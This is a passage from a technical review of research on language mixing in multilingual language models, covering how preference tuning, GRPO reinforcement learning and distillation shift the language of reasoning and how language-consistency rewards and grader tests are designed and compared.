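Preference tuning can increase language mixing, even if graders usually prefer answers without it. Marchisio and colleagues found in 2024 that preference tuning lowered word-level pass rates, which means more answers contained stray words. Oh and colleagues also saw more stray characters after preference tuning.

One explanation is that the penalty for mixing is too small compared with the differences in content. If a reward model deducts 0.2 for a stray word, but the answer containing it is otherwise better by 0.5, that answer still wins by 0.3, and training makes the whole answer more likely, including the stray word. Longer answers might score higher for their detail while also giving the model more chances to mix languages. Neither study tested this explanation.

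Lee and colleagues think the problem starts earlier, because pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning don't penalize mixing. They measured the loss of two small models, SmolLM2 and OLMo2, on Korean answers and on language-confused versions of the same answers. The loss fell on both sets of answers during pretraining, and they conclude that the models weren't learning to disfavor mixing. But a model that gets better at Korean will also get better at predicting the Korean parts of a mixed answer, so the gap between the two losses would be better evidence than the fall in either.

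They then added a penalty with a method called ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimization. It trains on a chosen and a rejected response together:

loss = ordinary loss on the chosen response + λ × ln(1 + odds(rejected) / odds(chosen))

The odds are p / (1 − p), where p is the geometric mean of the model's token probabilities for an answer. λ sets the strength of the penalty. If p is 0.5 for a Korean answer and 0.2 for its English version, the odds are 1 and 0.25, and the penalty is 0.22λ. If p is the same for both, the penalty rises to 0.69λ.

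ORPO almost eliminated language confusion. At a temperature of 1.2, an average of only 30% of OLMo2's sentences were at least 90% Korean before training, compared with 99% after training. Scores on a test of Korean general knowledge didn't drop noticeably.

However, ordinary fine-tuning on the Korean answers did nearly as well without penalizing the rejected ones, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the contrast between the two responses, did much worse. So a missing penalty can't be the whole explanation. DPO may have done worse because its loss depends only on how far the model separates the two responses relative to its starting point, whereas ORPO and ordinary fine-tuning train the model directly to write the Korean answer. Lee and colleagues leave the question open.

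The repair may also have overcorrected. At a temperature of 0.7, the ORPO version of OLMo2 wrote 99.98% of its words in Korean by the paper's count, which leaves very little room for names such as Python or for the glosses that the count penalizes.

Some developers penalize language mixing with a separate rule instead of relying on the reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on NVIDIA's reasoning models, describes one for purely English prompts. If the answer or the reasoning trace contains any non-English token, the response receives the lowest score in its batch minus 10. For example, in a batch with scores of 3.1, 2.4 and −1.0, a mixed response that would have earned 3.1 gets −11.0. The training algorithm compares responses with one another, so this one counts as the worst regardless of how good its content is.

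This fixes the problem of too small a penalty, but as described, it applies the strict rule without exception, even when an English speaker asks for a Japanese phrase. It also covers the trace, which the reward model normally doesn't read.

Developers can put a rule about language in an AI judge's instructions. The judge prompt in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) lists using the right language as its first criterion, ahead of answering the request. It makes an exception only if the user explicitly asks for another language. This exception covers "Reply in Turkish" but not a Korean request to revise an English email. The prompt doesn't mention stray words from another language, though a judge might count them under the fluency criterion.

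### Testing graders with matched pairs

None of these tests shows whether graders penalize useful mixing. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire et al., 2025) found that reward models score text in African American Language lower than text in mainstream American English. A dialect isn't a mixture of languages, but a grader that marks down a legitimate way of writing English might also mark down a legitimate mixture of Hindi and English.

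A better test would use matched pairs, two versions of one answer that differ only in the feature being tested. It would need to include both mixing that a good grader should accept and mixing it should penalize. The cases below would cover most of the differences between possible grading rules.

| Matched versions | What a good grader would do | Nearest existing test of graders |
|---|---|---|
| Korean answer with 약, or with 药 in its place | Score 약 higher | Inserted words in MM-Eval |
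| Korean answer with an ambiguous 약, or with 약(藥) | Score the gloss at least as high | None known |
| Reply to a user who mixes Hindi and English, in that mixture or in English only | Score the mixture at least as high | None known |
| Chinese programming answer with "ReLU", or with only the Chinese term | Score "ReLU" at least as high | None known |
| Answer to a Korean question, in Korean or in English | Score the Korean clearly higher | Yin's translated pairs, with judges told to ignore language |
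| Correct answer with 药, or a clean answer with the wrong dose | Score the correct answer higher | None known |

The last row, unlike the others, also changes the content. It would catch a grader with the opposite fault, which is penalizing a stray character more than a dangerous error.

Each clean answer would also need a control version with a small fault in the same language, such as a misspelled Korean word in the same place as 药. For every answer, the tester would calculate

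language effect = [r(mixed) − r(clean)] − [r(control) − r(clean)]

The clean score cancels, leaving r(mixed) − r(control). If 药 lowers the score by 0.5 points and the misspelling lowers it by 0.4, only 0.1 points of the penalty are specific to language. The tester should still report each drop, because a grader that ignores all small faults would also show a language effect of zero.

The raw scores of different reward models aren't comparable, so the test could measure each model's score drops relative to its drop for a wrong dose. If 药 lowers the score by 0.5 points and the wrong dose lowers it by 5, the penalty for the stray character is a tenth of the penalty for the wrong dose. Native speakers could rate the same pairs to show whether that ratio is reasonable, and they should include Koreans who can't read simplified Chinese.

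Tests of AI judges should present every pair in both orders, because order alone often changed the outcome in Yin's comparisons. The judge should also score each version separately, without the other for comparison, because a stray character may be easy to notice when it is the only difference between two answers shown side by side.

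## How training on correct answers alone changes the language of reasoning

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers can change the language a model reasons in, because it reinforces whatever the model wrote in its successful attempts. Some models trained this way switch languages more often within a reasoning trace. Others come to reason almost entirely in one language, usually English, even when the prompt is in Korean or Ukrainian.

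### How GRPO works

Most of the experiments use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model first writes a group of attempts at the same problem (DeepSeek used 16). A program gives each attempt a reward r, say 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then calculates each attempt's advantage, which compares it with the rest of the group:

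A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here mean(r) and std(r) are the average and the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model to raise the group's average value of

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − βD

where ρ_i is the attempt's probability under the adjusted model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. If the advantage is positive, making the attempt more likely raises the total. If it is negative, making the attempt less likely does. The clipping removes the incentive to change any probability too much in one update. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for moving.

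The advantage applies to the whole attempt, including the reasoning trace.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a math problem, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Five attempts are in one language, and two of those are correct. The other three mix languages, and two of those are correct. Four of the eight are correct, so the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.

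| Attempts | Correct | Wrong | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five in one language | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Three mixed | 2 | 1 | +1 |

On balance, the update makes mixing more likely, although the program checked only the answers. A single group is little evidence of the value of mixing, since one more failure among the mixed attempts would have reversed the effect. But if mixed attempts succeed more often over thousands of groups, the small effects add up to more mixing.

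When all the attempts in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group doesn't make any of the attempts more or less likely. A correct attempt gets the largest advantage when it is the only one in its group. In a group of eight, that advantage is about +2.65, and each of the other attempts gets −0.38. So if a model solves a hard Korean problem only in the one attempt where it reasons in English, GRPO strongly reinforces that English trace.

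### Rewarding answers and getting Chinese

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) tested this mechanism in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* by building a link between language and success into a model. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 4 E4B on multiple-choice science questions, each labeled A or B. On A questions, the model learned to answer correctly after reasoning in English and to refuse after reasoning in Chinese. On B questions, it learned the reverse.

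They then ran GRPO on B questions only and rewarded only correct final answers. After 200 updates, the share of B questions on which the model reasoned in Chinese had risen from 42% to 97%, and its accuracy on them had risen from 38% to 87%. Chinese reasoning also rose on A questions, from 40% to 95%, but accuracy on them fell from 55% to 11% because the model had learned to refuse those questions after reasoning in Chinese.

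This is the clearest evidence that rewarding answers can by itself determine the language of reasoning, because the same model answered the same questions before and after training. But the experiment relied on an artificial link between language and success that real models don't have. Barzdukas and colleagues classified each trace by its first few letters or characters, so the experiment can't show whether the model mixed languages later on.

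Their mathematical analysis adds a complication. They treat a model as a mixture of fixed ways of responding, where way i has a share w_i of the responses and an average reward r_i. Each way has an underlying score that determines its share, and training changes that score at the rate

w_i × (r_i − average reward)

Ways of reasoning that get less reward than the best one eventually die out, but among those that tie for best, the most common grows fastest. Suppose 60% of a model's traces are in English and 20% are in Chinese, and both kinds are right 80% of the time. The other 20% are muddled and right 40% of the time. The average reward is 0.72, which is 0.08 less than English and Chinese traces get. The score for English therefore rises at 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.048 and the score for Chinese at 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.016, so English's lead grows even though the two are equally accurate.

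A drift toward English therefore doesn't prove that the model reasons better in English. But the result comes from a simplified model, and Barzdukas and colleagues note that equally good ways of responding would keep their proportions under a different update rule, the natural gradient.

### Mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero and other models

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known large model trained this way. DeepSeek started from a base model, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and rewarded only correct answers and the required format. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its reasoning traces were hard to read and occasionally mixed English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the mixing to the base model's training on several languages, especially those two.

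*Magistral* (2025) describes a similar experience at the French company Mistral. In early experiments with no constraint on language, its models often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. The text was coherent, but Mistral considered the mixing undesirable for users. Both companies responded by adding a language-consistency reward.

The penalty for moving away from the reference copy, which might have kept the models' language from changing, was weak or absent. DeepSeek set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the reference would have drifted with the model. Mistral removed the penalty.

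These accounts come from people who watched the training, but they don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from habits the base models already had. Li and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing models from successive training stages on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. They had already found some mixing in a base model on the same problems. The table gives their results for Chinese prompts.

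| Model | Training after pretraining | Problems with a language switch | Average tokens between switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% | 668 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and preference tuning | 8.8% | 1,987 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Includes correctness-based reinforcement learning | 77.4% | 217 |
| QwQ-32B | Includes correctness-based reinforcement learning | 29.2% | 586 |
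| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning and preference tuning | 8.4% | 3,575 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning for correctness and format | 10.9% | 7,049 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with a language-consistency reward | 27.1% | 688 |

Li and colleagues conclude that correctness-based reinforcement learning triggers language mixing. QwQ-32B-Preview is their strongest case. Its traces were longer than the instruct model's, which gave it more chances to switch, but it also switched languages more often per token, about nine times as often as the instruct model and three times as often as the base model. With English prompts, no model in the table switched on more than 0.6% of problems.

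R1-Zero's results don't fit this pattern. DeepSeek introduced the language-consistency reward because of mixing like R1-Zero's, yet in this test R1-Zero switched languages on fewer problems than R1, which was trained with that reward. R1-Zero also switched about half as often per token as DeepSeek-V3, which had no such reinforcement learning.

Li and colleagues suggest that their decoding method may be responsible. They always took the most likely token, whereas DeepSeek sampled at a temperature of 1 during training. If R1-Zero's English words were usually its second or third choice, always taking the most likely token would hide them. But Li and colleagues tested R1 the same way, so the explanation requires that R1's English words ranked first more often than R1-Zero's. Sampling both models at a temperature of 1 would test this.

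R1-Zero switched languages less often than R1 but wrote a larger share of its tokens in a language other than the prompt's (0.82% versus 0.38%), so which model mixes languages more also depends on the measure.

Other differences between the models make the comparison even less certain. The gap between the two versions of QwQ is much larger than the gap between the later version and the base model. Li and colleagues suspect the Qwen team added a language constraint to the later version. They also acknowledge that models trained with reinforcement learning usually go through other stages, such as supervised fine-tuning, and call their conclusion preliminary.

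### Following one model through training

Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, give a closer comparison because the model family and most of the training data stay the same. Li and colleagues tested checkpoints of Tina-Open-RS1, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and then trained with GRPO. On English problems, the share of responses with a language switch rose from 25.0% before GRPO to 65.6% at step 400 and 100% at step 1,800.

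At the start, mixed responses averaged a score of 0.438 and one-language responses 0.281. Mixed responses kept scoring higher through step 800, as in the eight-attempt example. At step 1,200, one-language responses scored higher, 0.611 against 0.555, but the share of mixed responses still went on to reach 100%.

The reversal may be noise. Every percentage in the results is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests 64 responses per checkpoint. If so, only nine responses at step 1,200 were in a single language.

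The scores also appear to compare each kind of response with the average of all responses at that checkpoint, whereas GRPO compares attempts at the same problem. If the model mixed languages more on easy problems, mixed responses would score higher overall even if they did no better than other attempts at the same problem. The experiment is therefore good evidence that mixing increased during this run, but weaker evidence about the cause. It also involves only one small model, and in the same researchers' main test, two larger models distilled from R1 never switched languages when given English prompts.

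Mixed-language responses don't always score higher. *Logic-RL* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on logic puzzles, found that they earned lower rewards. By the arithmetic of the example, training should then discourage mixing. These scores don't show whether mixing itself made the responses better or worse.

### Drifting into one language

Park and colleagues found a different outcome, which they call cross-lingual collapse. In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), they translated GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, into five languages and used GRPO to train three small models in each language. The table gives the percentage of words the models wrote in the prompt language before and after training. OLMo 2 had learned mainly from English text, while the other two models had more multilingual training.

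| Prompt language | OLMo 2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 75.8 → 0.3 | 95.5 → 94.1 | 92.3 → 92.9 |
| Japanese | 86.2 → 2.3 | 97.0 → 96.4 | 96.5 → 95.8 |
| Korean | 93.7 → 14.3 | 90.5 → 82.4 | 96.7 → 94.3 |
| Thai | 81.7 → 1.4 | 94.2 → 84.1 | 87.2 → 8.3 |
| Ukrainian | 75.8 → 0.3 | 82.9 → 0.3 | 98.8 → 99.3 |

OLMo 2 switched almost entirely to English whatever the prompt language. Llama and Qwen stayed in the prompt language for Chinese and Japanese, and mostly did for Korean. Park and colleagues conclude that drift is worst in languages with little training text, such as Thai and Ukrainian. But Llama switched away from Ukrainian and largely kept Thai, while Qwen did the opposite, so the amount of training text can't be the only factor.

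The change can be abrupt. Llama switched from Ukrainian to English between about training steps 100 and 250, and its accuracy jumped over the same period. In one example, the model got a problem wrong in Ukrainian at step 100 and solved it in English at step 200.

Accuracy can also rise without a change of language. Llama gained 17.1 percentage points on the Ukrainian problems, where it switched to English, and 16.3 points on the Thai problems, where it mostly stayed in Thai.

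In a full collapse, the answer is in English as well as the reasoning. One Japanese question asks how many flowers are in a vase with four roses and seven more dahlias than roses. The trained model responds entirely in English and calls the dahlias daisies. It still reaches the correct total of 15, so a program that checked only the number would give it full marks.

### When models mix and when they collapse

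The relative strength of a model's languages seems to matter, though the conditions in these studies differ too much for a firm rule. Most of the evidence for switching within a trace comes from models that are strong in both English and Chinese, where neither language may be successful enough to replace the other. Collapse is more likely when the model is much better at solving problems in English. Before GRPO, a larger, 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model solved 35.8% of the GSM8K problems in English but not in Chinese. After GRPO on the Chinese problems, it too reasoned almost entirely in English, and that share fell to 9.9%.

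Training on harder problems can cause a model's use of the prompt language to collapse. When Park and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on the Korean GSM8K problems alone, 94.0% of its words on that test were still Korean after 2,000 steps. Adding harder problems to the training reduced this to 14.5%. They suggest that difficulty widens the gap between a model's ability in English and in Korean. GRPO could also contribute, because it gives a large advantage to a response that is the only correct one in its group. The shift away from Korean also appeared on general-knowledge questions in Korean, where the share of Korean words was 71.6% without the harder problems and 23.4% with them.

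The harder problems alone don't seem to be the cause. When Park and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on the same easy and hard problems, the model still wrote 96.8% of its words in Korean. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the fine-tuning examples included Korean solutions to imitate, whereas GRPO left the model free to write its own.

Sampling settings during training matter as much as the reward. For Llama on the Ukrainian problems, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 raised the share of its words in Ukrainian after training from 0.3% to 81.2%, but reduced accuracy from 70.9% to 65.6%. The language shift is probably because a lower temperature makes English attempts rarer, and GRPO can reinforce only what the model writes.

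In the Apple study *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) faced the same limit. They rewarded reasoning in a given non-English language only if at least 2.5% of a model's initial traces were already in it. Their study is much larger than the others, with nine models and 11 training languages, but every run rewarded the use of a particular language as well as correct answers, so it can't show which languages models would reason in if only correctness were rewarded. The effects varied so much between models and languages that they warn against drawing conclusions from a single model.

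The languages of the training prompts also affect the language of reasoning, but not in a consistent direction. DeepSeek noticed more mixing when the prompts were in several languages. In Park and colleagues' tests, adding Korean problems to the Ukrainian ones didn't prevent Llama's collapse, but adding Korean, Chinese and English problems left 79.6% of its words in Ukrainian.

Even models that keep to the prompt language mix in some English. Park and colleagues show a Korean solution with English headings such as "Initial Investment", and a Chinese one that names Dijkstra's algorithm in Latin letters. They count both as foreign words, although the algorithm's name is a normal technical term.

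The before-and-after experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can change the language of reasoning, because they hold the model family and the starting point fixed. They are less informative about large commercial models, because most of the models tested were small and the outcome could depend on temperature, difficulty and the mix of languages in the prompts.

### Mixing passed on by distillation

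A model can also learn to mix languages in its reasoning through distillation, without any reinforcement learning of its own, because it may copy the larger model's mix of languages along with its methods. Wang and colleagues found that average entropy on the logic puzzles rose less for the two Qwen models than for Llama 70B. It rose from 0.10 to 0.18 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 0.17 to 0.26 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

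Copying can't fully explain the mixing, because all three distilled models mixed languages more than R1, which had an average entropy of 0.15. Training on English and Chinese traces may have weakened their habit of reasoning in the prompt language without completely replacing it. But with Chinese prompts, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model mixed less after training, with its entropy falling from 0.26 to 0.09. Wang and colleagues also used each model's recommended sampling settings, so some of the differences could come from the settings instead of the training.

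Further reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily stop language mixing. Park and colleagues further trained a Qwen model distilled from R1, using GRPO on Korean problems, and the share of Korean words in its output fell steeply.

Distilled models can also answer in the wrong language. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested models in eight languages. In one test, the models could reason in any language but were told which language to answer in. On the hardest problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 used the requested language less than 90% of the time in six of the eight languages. In the study's main tests, the language consistency of models without reasoning training stayed comparatively stable as the problems got harder. These are different models with different training data, so the contrast doesn't show that reinforcement learning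 or distillation caused the errors.

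## Experiments that add a reward for staying in one language

A large enough language-consistency reward can stop reinforcement learning from changing the language a model reasons in. The measured drop in accuracy ranges from less than half a percentage point in one experiment to about 18 points in another. Most of the experiments compare reasoning in English with reasoning in another language, so they are better evidence about replacing English than about removing a few stray words.

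### DeepSeek's reward

To train R1, DeepSeek calculated

language reward = target-language words in the trace / all words in the trace

and added it to the model's other rewards, on general requests as well as reasoning problems. A correct solution entirely in the target language earns 1 point for the answer and 1 for the language. If only 60% of the words are in the target language, it earns 1.6 points.

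*DeepSeek-R1* reports a test of this reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1. The model's language consistency gradually fell during reinforcement learning without the reward and held steady with it. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, but coding scores were slightly lower with the reward.

This is one of the few direct tests of how much suppressing mixing hurts performance, because the comparison run was free to mix. But it covers one small model, and a gap of a point or two between single runs on one benchmark is weak evidence because it could be chance. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model on Greek reasoning three times, changing only the random seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, though reinforcement learning may vary less than that.

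The reward also didn't eliminate mixing in R1. In the earlier tests on Chinese mathematics problems, 0.38% of R1's tokens were in another language. A trace with that much mixing loses only about 0.004 points, compared with the 1 point it earns for a correct answer. Later stages of R1's training could also have reintroduced some of the switches.

### How the formula changes what training favors

The earlier group of eight attempts shows how much depends on the way a developer combines language with correctness. Suppose that the one-language attempts are entirely in the target language and that each mixed attempt has 60% of its words in it. The table gives the number of attempts of each kind in parentheses and compares correctness alone with three language rewards:

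- **Added share:** 1 point for a correct answer, plus the share of target-language words, as in R1.
- **Bonus if correct:** 1 point for a correct answer, plus half a point if it is also in one language.
- **Both required:** 1 point if the answer is correct and in one language, and otherwise nothing.

| Reward | One language, correct (2) | One language, wrong (3) | Mixed, correct (2) | Mixed, wrong (1) | Group mean | One-language total relative to the mean |
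|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Added share | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.35 | +0.25 |
| Bonus if correct | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.625 | −0.125 |
| Both required | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | +0.75 |

The last column is the total reward of the five one-language attempts minus five times the group's mean. With the added share, for example, they earn 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7 points, which is 0.25 more than 5 × 1.35 = 6.75. The mixed attempts always have the opposite total. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which changes the size of these totals but not their signs.

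The added share favors one language, but it also rewards wrong answers. If all eight attempts were wrong, those in the target language would still score higher, and training would make them more likely.

The half-point bonus avoids this problem, but training still slightly favors mixing in this group. The bonus would have to exceed two-thirds of a point to prevent that. It works better when mixing brings no advantage. For example, if all eight attempts were correct, the one-language total would be about +0.94.

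Requiring both a correct answer and the target language has the strongest effect, but it gives a correct mixed-language solution the same score as a wrong answer. If a model never solves a problem in the target language, every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Some developers use a multiplier instead of an added reward. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) multiplies the whole reward by a language and script score between 0 and 1. If that score were the share of target-language words, a correct mixed attempt in the example would earn 0.6 and the one-language total would be zero.

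Dividing by the standard deviation can also make a trivial penalty count as much as a serious one. Suppose all eight attempts are correct, but one loses 0.01 points for a stray word. Its advantage is −2.65, the same as if it were the only wrong answer in the group, because the division rescales even tiny differences. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), which covers training in Indian languages, avoids this by never dividing by less than 0.05, which would make the advantage in this example about −0.2.

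### Wrong answers that earn the language reward

The problem of paying for wrong answers also arises in practice. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on competition mathematics in the six official languages of the United Nations. They began with

reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × language

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and "language" is a score from 0 to 1. In this phase, 63.1% of all the positive reward went to wrong answers. They then switched to

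reward = correct × (0.7 + 0.3 × language)

which gives a wrong answer nothing. In the five languages other than English, the final model solved 60.1% of the problems and kept to the requested language in 99.8% of its traces. A comparison model that they rewarded only for correctness solved 60.5% but kept to the requested language in just 8.7%.

The language reward had a very large effect on the language of the responses and almost none on accuracy. The benefit of the second formula is less clear. Within 16 tries, the model could produce a correct, finished solution in the right language for 83.4% of problems after the first phase and 81.7% after the second. The second phase continued from the first with a shorter limit on responses, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the formula.

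### Nine models and 11 languages

The Apple study, *GRPO Beyond English*, is the broadest test of these rewards. Dobler and colleagues used nine models from the Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A program generated mathematics, logic and puzzle problems in 11 languages and made each kind of problem harder as the model improved. The researchers trained each model in each language separately and in all 11 together. Each run had 500 steps, with 512 attempts per step.

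A correct answer earned 1 point, plus half a point for following the output format and half a point for reasoning in the rewarded language. Wrong answers earned nothing. The rewarded language was English in some runs and the prompt language in others.

Both versions controlled the language well. When models were tested on prompts in the single language they had trained on, those rewarded for English used English in 90.7% of their attempts, and those rewarded for the prompt language used that language in 94.9%.

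But the second group didn't always learn the intended rule. When prompted in a language they had not trained on, these models reasoned in their training language 51.0% of the time and in the prompt language only 35.0%. A model trained in Thai might reason in Thai about an Italian question, which doesn't help an Italian reader. Models trained on all 11 languages together consistently matched the prompt, even in new languages.

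Reasoning in English was more accurate. On languages seen in training, its average advantage ranged from 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model. The advantage was much larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese and German. On easy mathematics, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model scored at least 10 points higher with the reward for English after training on Spanish, Thai or Swahili alone, and 6.6 points higher after training on all 11 languages together.

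The average advantages come from only five of the nine models. Dobler and colleagues left out eight pairs of runs in which a reward had failed to control the language, but including them would lower the average advantage only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. More importantly, they rewarded the prompt language only where a model already used it some of the time, which excluded the models that would probably have struggled most.

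Some of the losses behind these averages were also severe. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma model became much worse at easy mathematics after training with a reward for reasoning in Swahili, as did the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model after training with a reward for Bengali. Both improved substantially on the same tasks when the reward was for English instead. There was no such loss when the smaller model was rewarded for Bengali or the larger one for Swahili.

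Other losses occurred even when the reward was for English. After training on Swahili or Telugu prompts, the already post-trained versions of Qwen3 became much worse at unfamiliar tasks with English content. On hard mathematics, the 4-billion-parameter version lost an average of 15.7 points in the language it had trained on and 20.7 points in other languages. Training on English prompts mostly prevented these mathematics losses. The language of the prompts can therefore cause losses unrelated to a language-consistency reward.

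### Stricter rewards

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, wanted models to reason and answer entirely in the prompt language. Their reward is

- −1 if the language or the format is wrong
- correct × (1 + alignment) otherwise

An AI judge assigns the alignment score, from 0 to 1, by comparing the intermediate results in the trace with those in the model's own English solution to the same problem. A correct answer in the right language therefore earns between 1 and 2 points, and a wrong answer earns 0.

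This is harsher than requiring both. In the eight-attempt example, all three mixed attempts would get −1, lowering the group's mean to −0.125 even without an alignment bonus. The wrong one-language attempts, at 0, would then be above average, so training would reinforce them too.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained two models distilled from R1 on problems in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. They compared their strict reward with a reward for correctness alone and with a "soft" reward of 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for the right language. The table gives average percentages for the five languages on MMATH, a set of 374 mathematics problems.

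| Model | Training | Right language | Correct in any language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Before | 6.0 | 34.8 | 3.9 |
| 1.5B | Correctness only | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.5B | Soft reward | 0.0 | 46.8 | 0.0 |
| 1.5B | Strict reward, one round | 99.2 | 35.6 | 35.4 |
| 1.5B | Strict reward, two rounds | 99.5 | 42.7 | 42.5 |
| 7B | Before | 8.3 | 58.6 | 6.9 |
| 7B | Correctness only | 0.0 | 65.9 | 0.0 |
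| 7B | Soft reward | 76.0 | 56.6 | 43.1 |
| 7B | Strict reward, one round | 99.2 | 57.2 | 57.0 |
| 7B | Strict reward, two rounds | 99.4 | 61.8 | 61.7 |

The soft reward did not improve the smaller model's use of the right language. This may be because correctness earned 0.9 points and language only 0.1. With those weights, the one-language total in the eight-attempt example is −0.26, so training still favors mixing. The soft reward's effect on the larger model varied by language. That model used the right language at least 90% of the time in four of the languages but never in Korean.

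Zhang, Liang and colleagues modeled the soft reward on the one Mistral used for Magistral. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) says that Mistral's reward clearly improved consistency while reducing performance very little. Mistral's models are larger and were trained differently, so a small bonus may have been enough for them.

According to *Think Natively*, the strict reward almost overcomes the trade-off between language and accuracy. After two rounds, both models gave more correct answers in the right language than they had originally given in any language. But the original models are a lenient comparison, because one round of training on correctness alone produced more correct answers than two rounds with the strict reward, by 7 points for the smaller model and 4 for the larger one.

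The alignment score also makes the accuracy loss from the language rule look smaller. When Zhang, Liang and colleagues removed the score from the first round of the smaller model's training, accuracy fell from 35.6% to 31.7%, while the model still used the right language 99% of the time. Without the score, the language rule therefore lowered accuracy by about 18 points compared with rewarding correctness alone. The method also depends on a good judge, since a weaker one gave no benefit in the training languages.

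Strict rewards also give a model little to learn from in languages where it rarely succeeds. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance*, address this with a method called LANG. Its reward is 1 if the language, format and answer are all right, and otherwise 0. Early in training, the prompt also includes the beginning of another model's solution in the same language. The share of that solution shrinks according to

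share = ½ × (1 + cos(πt / T))

where t is the training step and T is the step at which the hints end. If the solution is 400 tokens long, the model sees all of it at the start, 341 tokens a quarter of the way through, 200 halfway and 58 at three-quarters. The hints end sooner for groups of languages in which the model already succeeds often enough.

Withdrawing the hints gradually matters. In a pilot experiment, a model that received hints throughout training earned higher rewards but did worse on tests without them, and its text became repetitive.

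On MMATH, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with LANG gave a correct answer in the right language 28.6% of the time, averaged over ten languages. The figure was 26.3% with an ordinary language-consistency reward, 24.4% with the *Think Natively* method and 3.3% with a reward for correctness alone. In Chinese, however, LANG scored 22.5%, below the 24.7% for the ordinary language-consistency reward.

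Fan and colleagues report a relative improvement of 24.1% on MMATH, averaged over four models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gain over the ordinary reward was 2.3 percentage points. Correct answers reasoned in English get no credit in these scores, so the scores can't show how much the language requirement reduced accuracy.

### Why the measured cost varies

The table lists the comparisons that do measure the loss in accuracy. Each figure is the accuracy with a reward for staying in the prompt language minus the accuracy in the comparison run.

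| Experiment | Comparison run | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Li and colleagues, 4B model | Correctness only | −0.4 |
| Dobler and colleagues, one training language | Reward for English | −1.3 to −4.1 |
| Dobler and colleagues, 1B Gemma model on easy mathematics, 11 training languages | Reward for English | −6.6 |
| Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 7B model, one round | Correctness only | About −9 |
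| Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 1.5B model, one round | Correctness only | About −14 |
| Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 1.5B model, one round without the alignment score | Correctness only | About −18 |

The size of the training run is one likely reason for the differences. Dobler and colleagues note that earlier studies found losses of 10 points or more with little or no training in the target language, and suggest that sustained training narrows the gap. This is consistent with *Think Natively*, where the second round raised the smaller model's accuracy by 7 points. A fair test would also give the correctness-only model a second round.

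The size of the loss also depends on the model. In *Think Natively*, the same reward in the same five languages lowered the smaller model's score by about 14 points and the larger model's by about 9. The loss also varies by language, as the results for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili show. The largest relative drop may be from an experiment by Hwang and colleagues, which *Show Your Work in Swahili* (Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model kept to Swahili after training with a language reward, but its accuracy on Swahili mathematics fell from 14.0% to between 2.1% and 3.7%.

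A model's starting ability in the target language probably explains much of the rest. Li, Li and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy, but they had first fine-tuned their model on tens of thousands of solutions in the six languages. When reinforcement learning began, the model already reasoned in the requested language 99.4% of the time. That fine-tuning had lowered accuracy in the five non-English languages from 76.2% to 61.4%, and the −0.4 in the table doesn't include this drop. Reasoning in more languages may not have caused it, though, because fine-tuning on English solutions alone reduced English accuracy by about as much.

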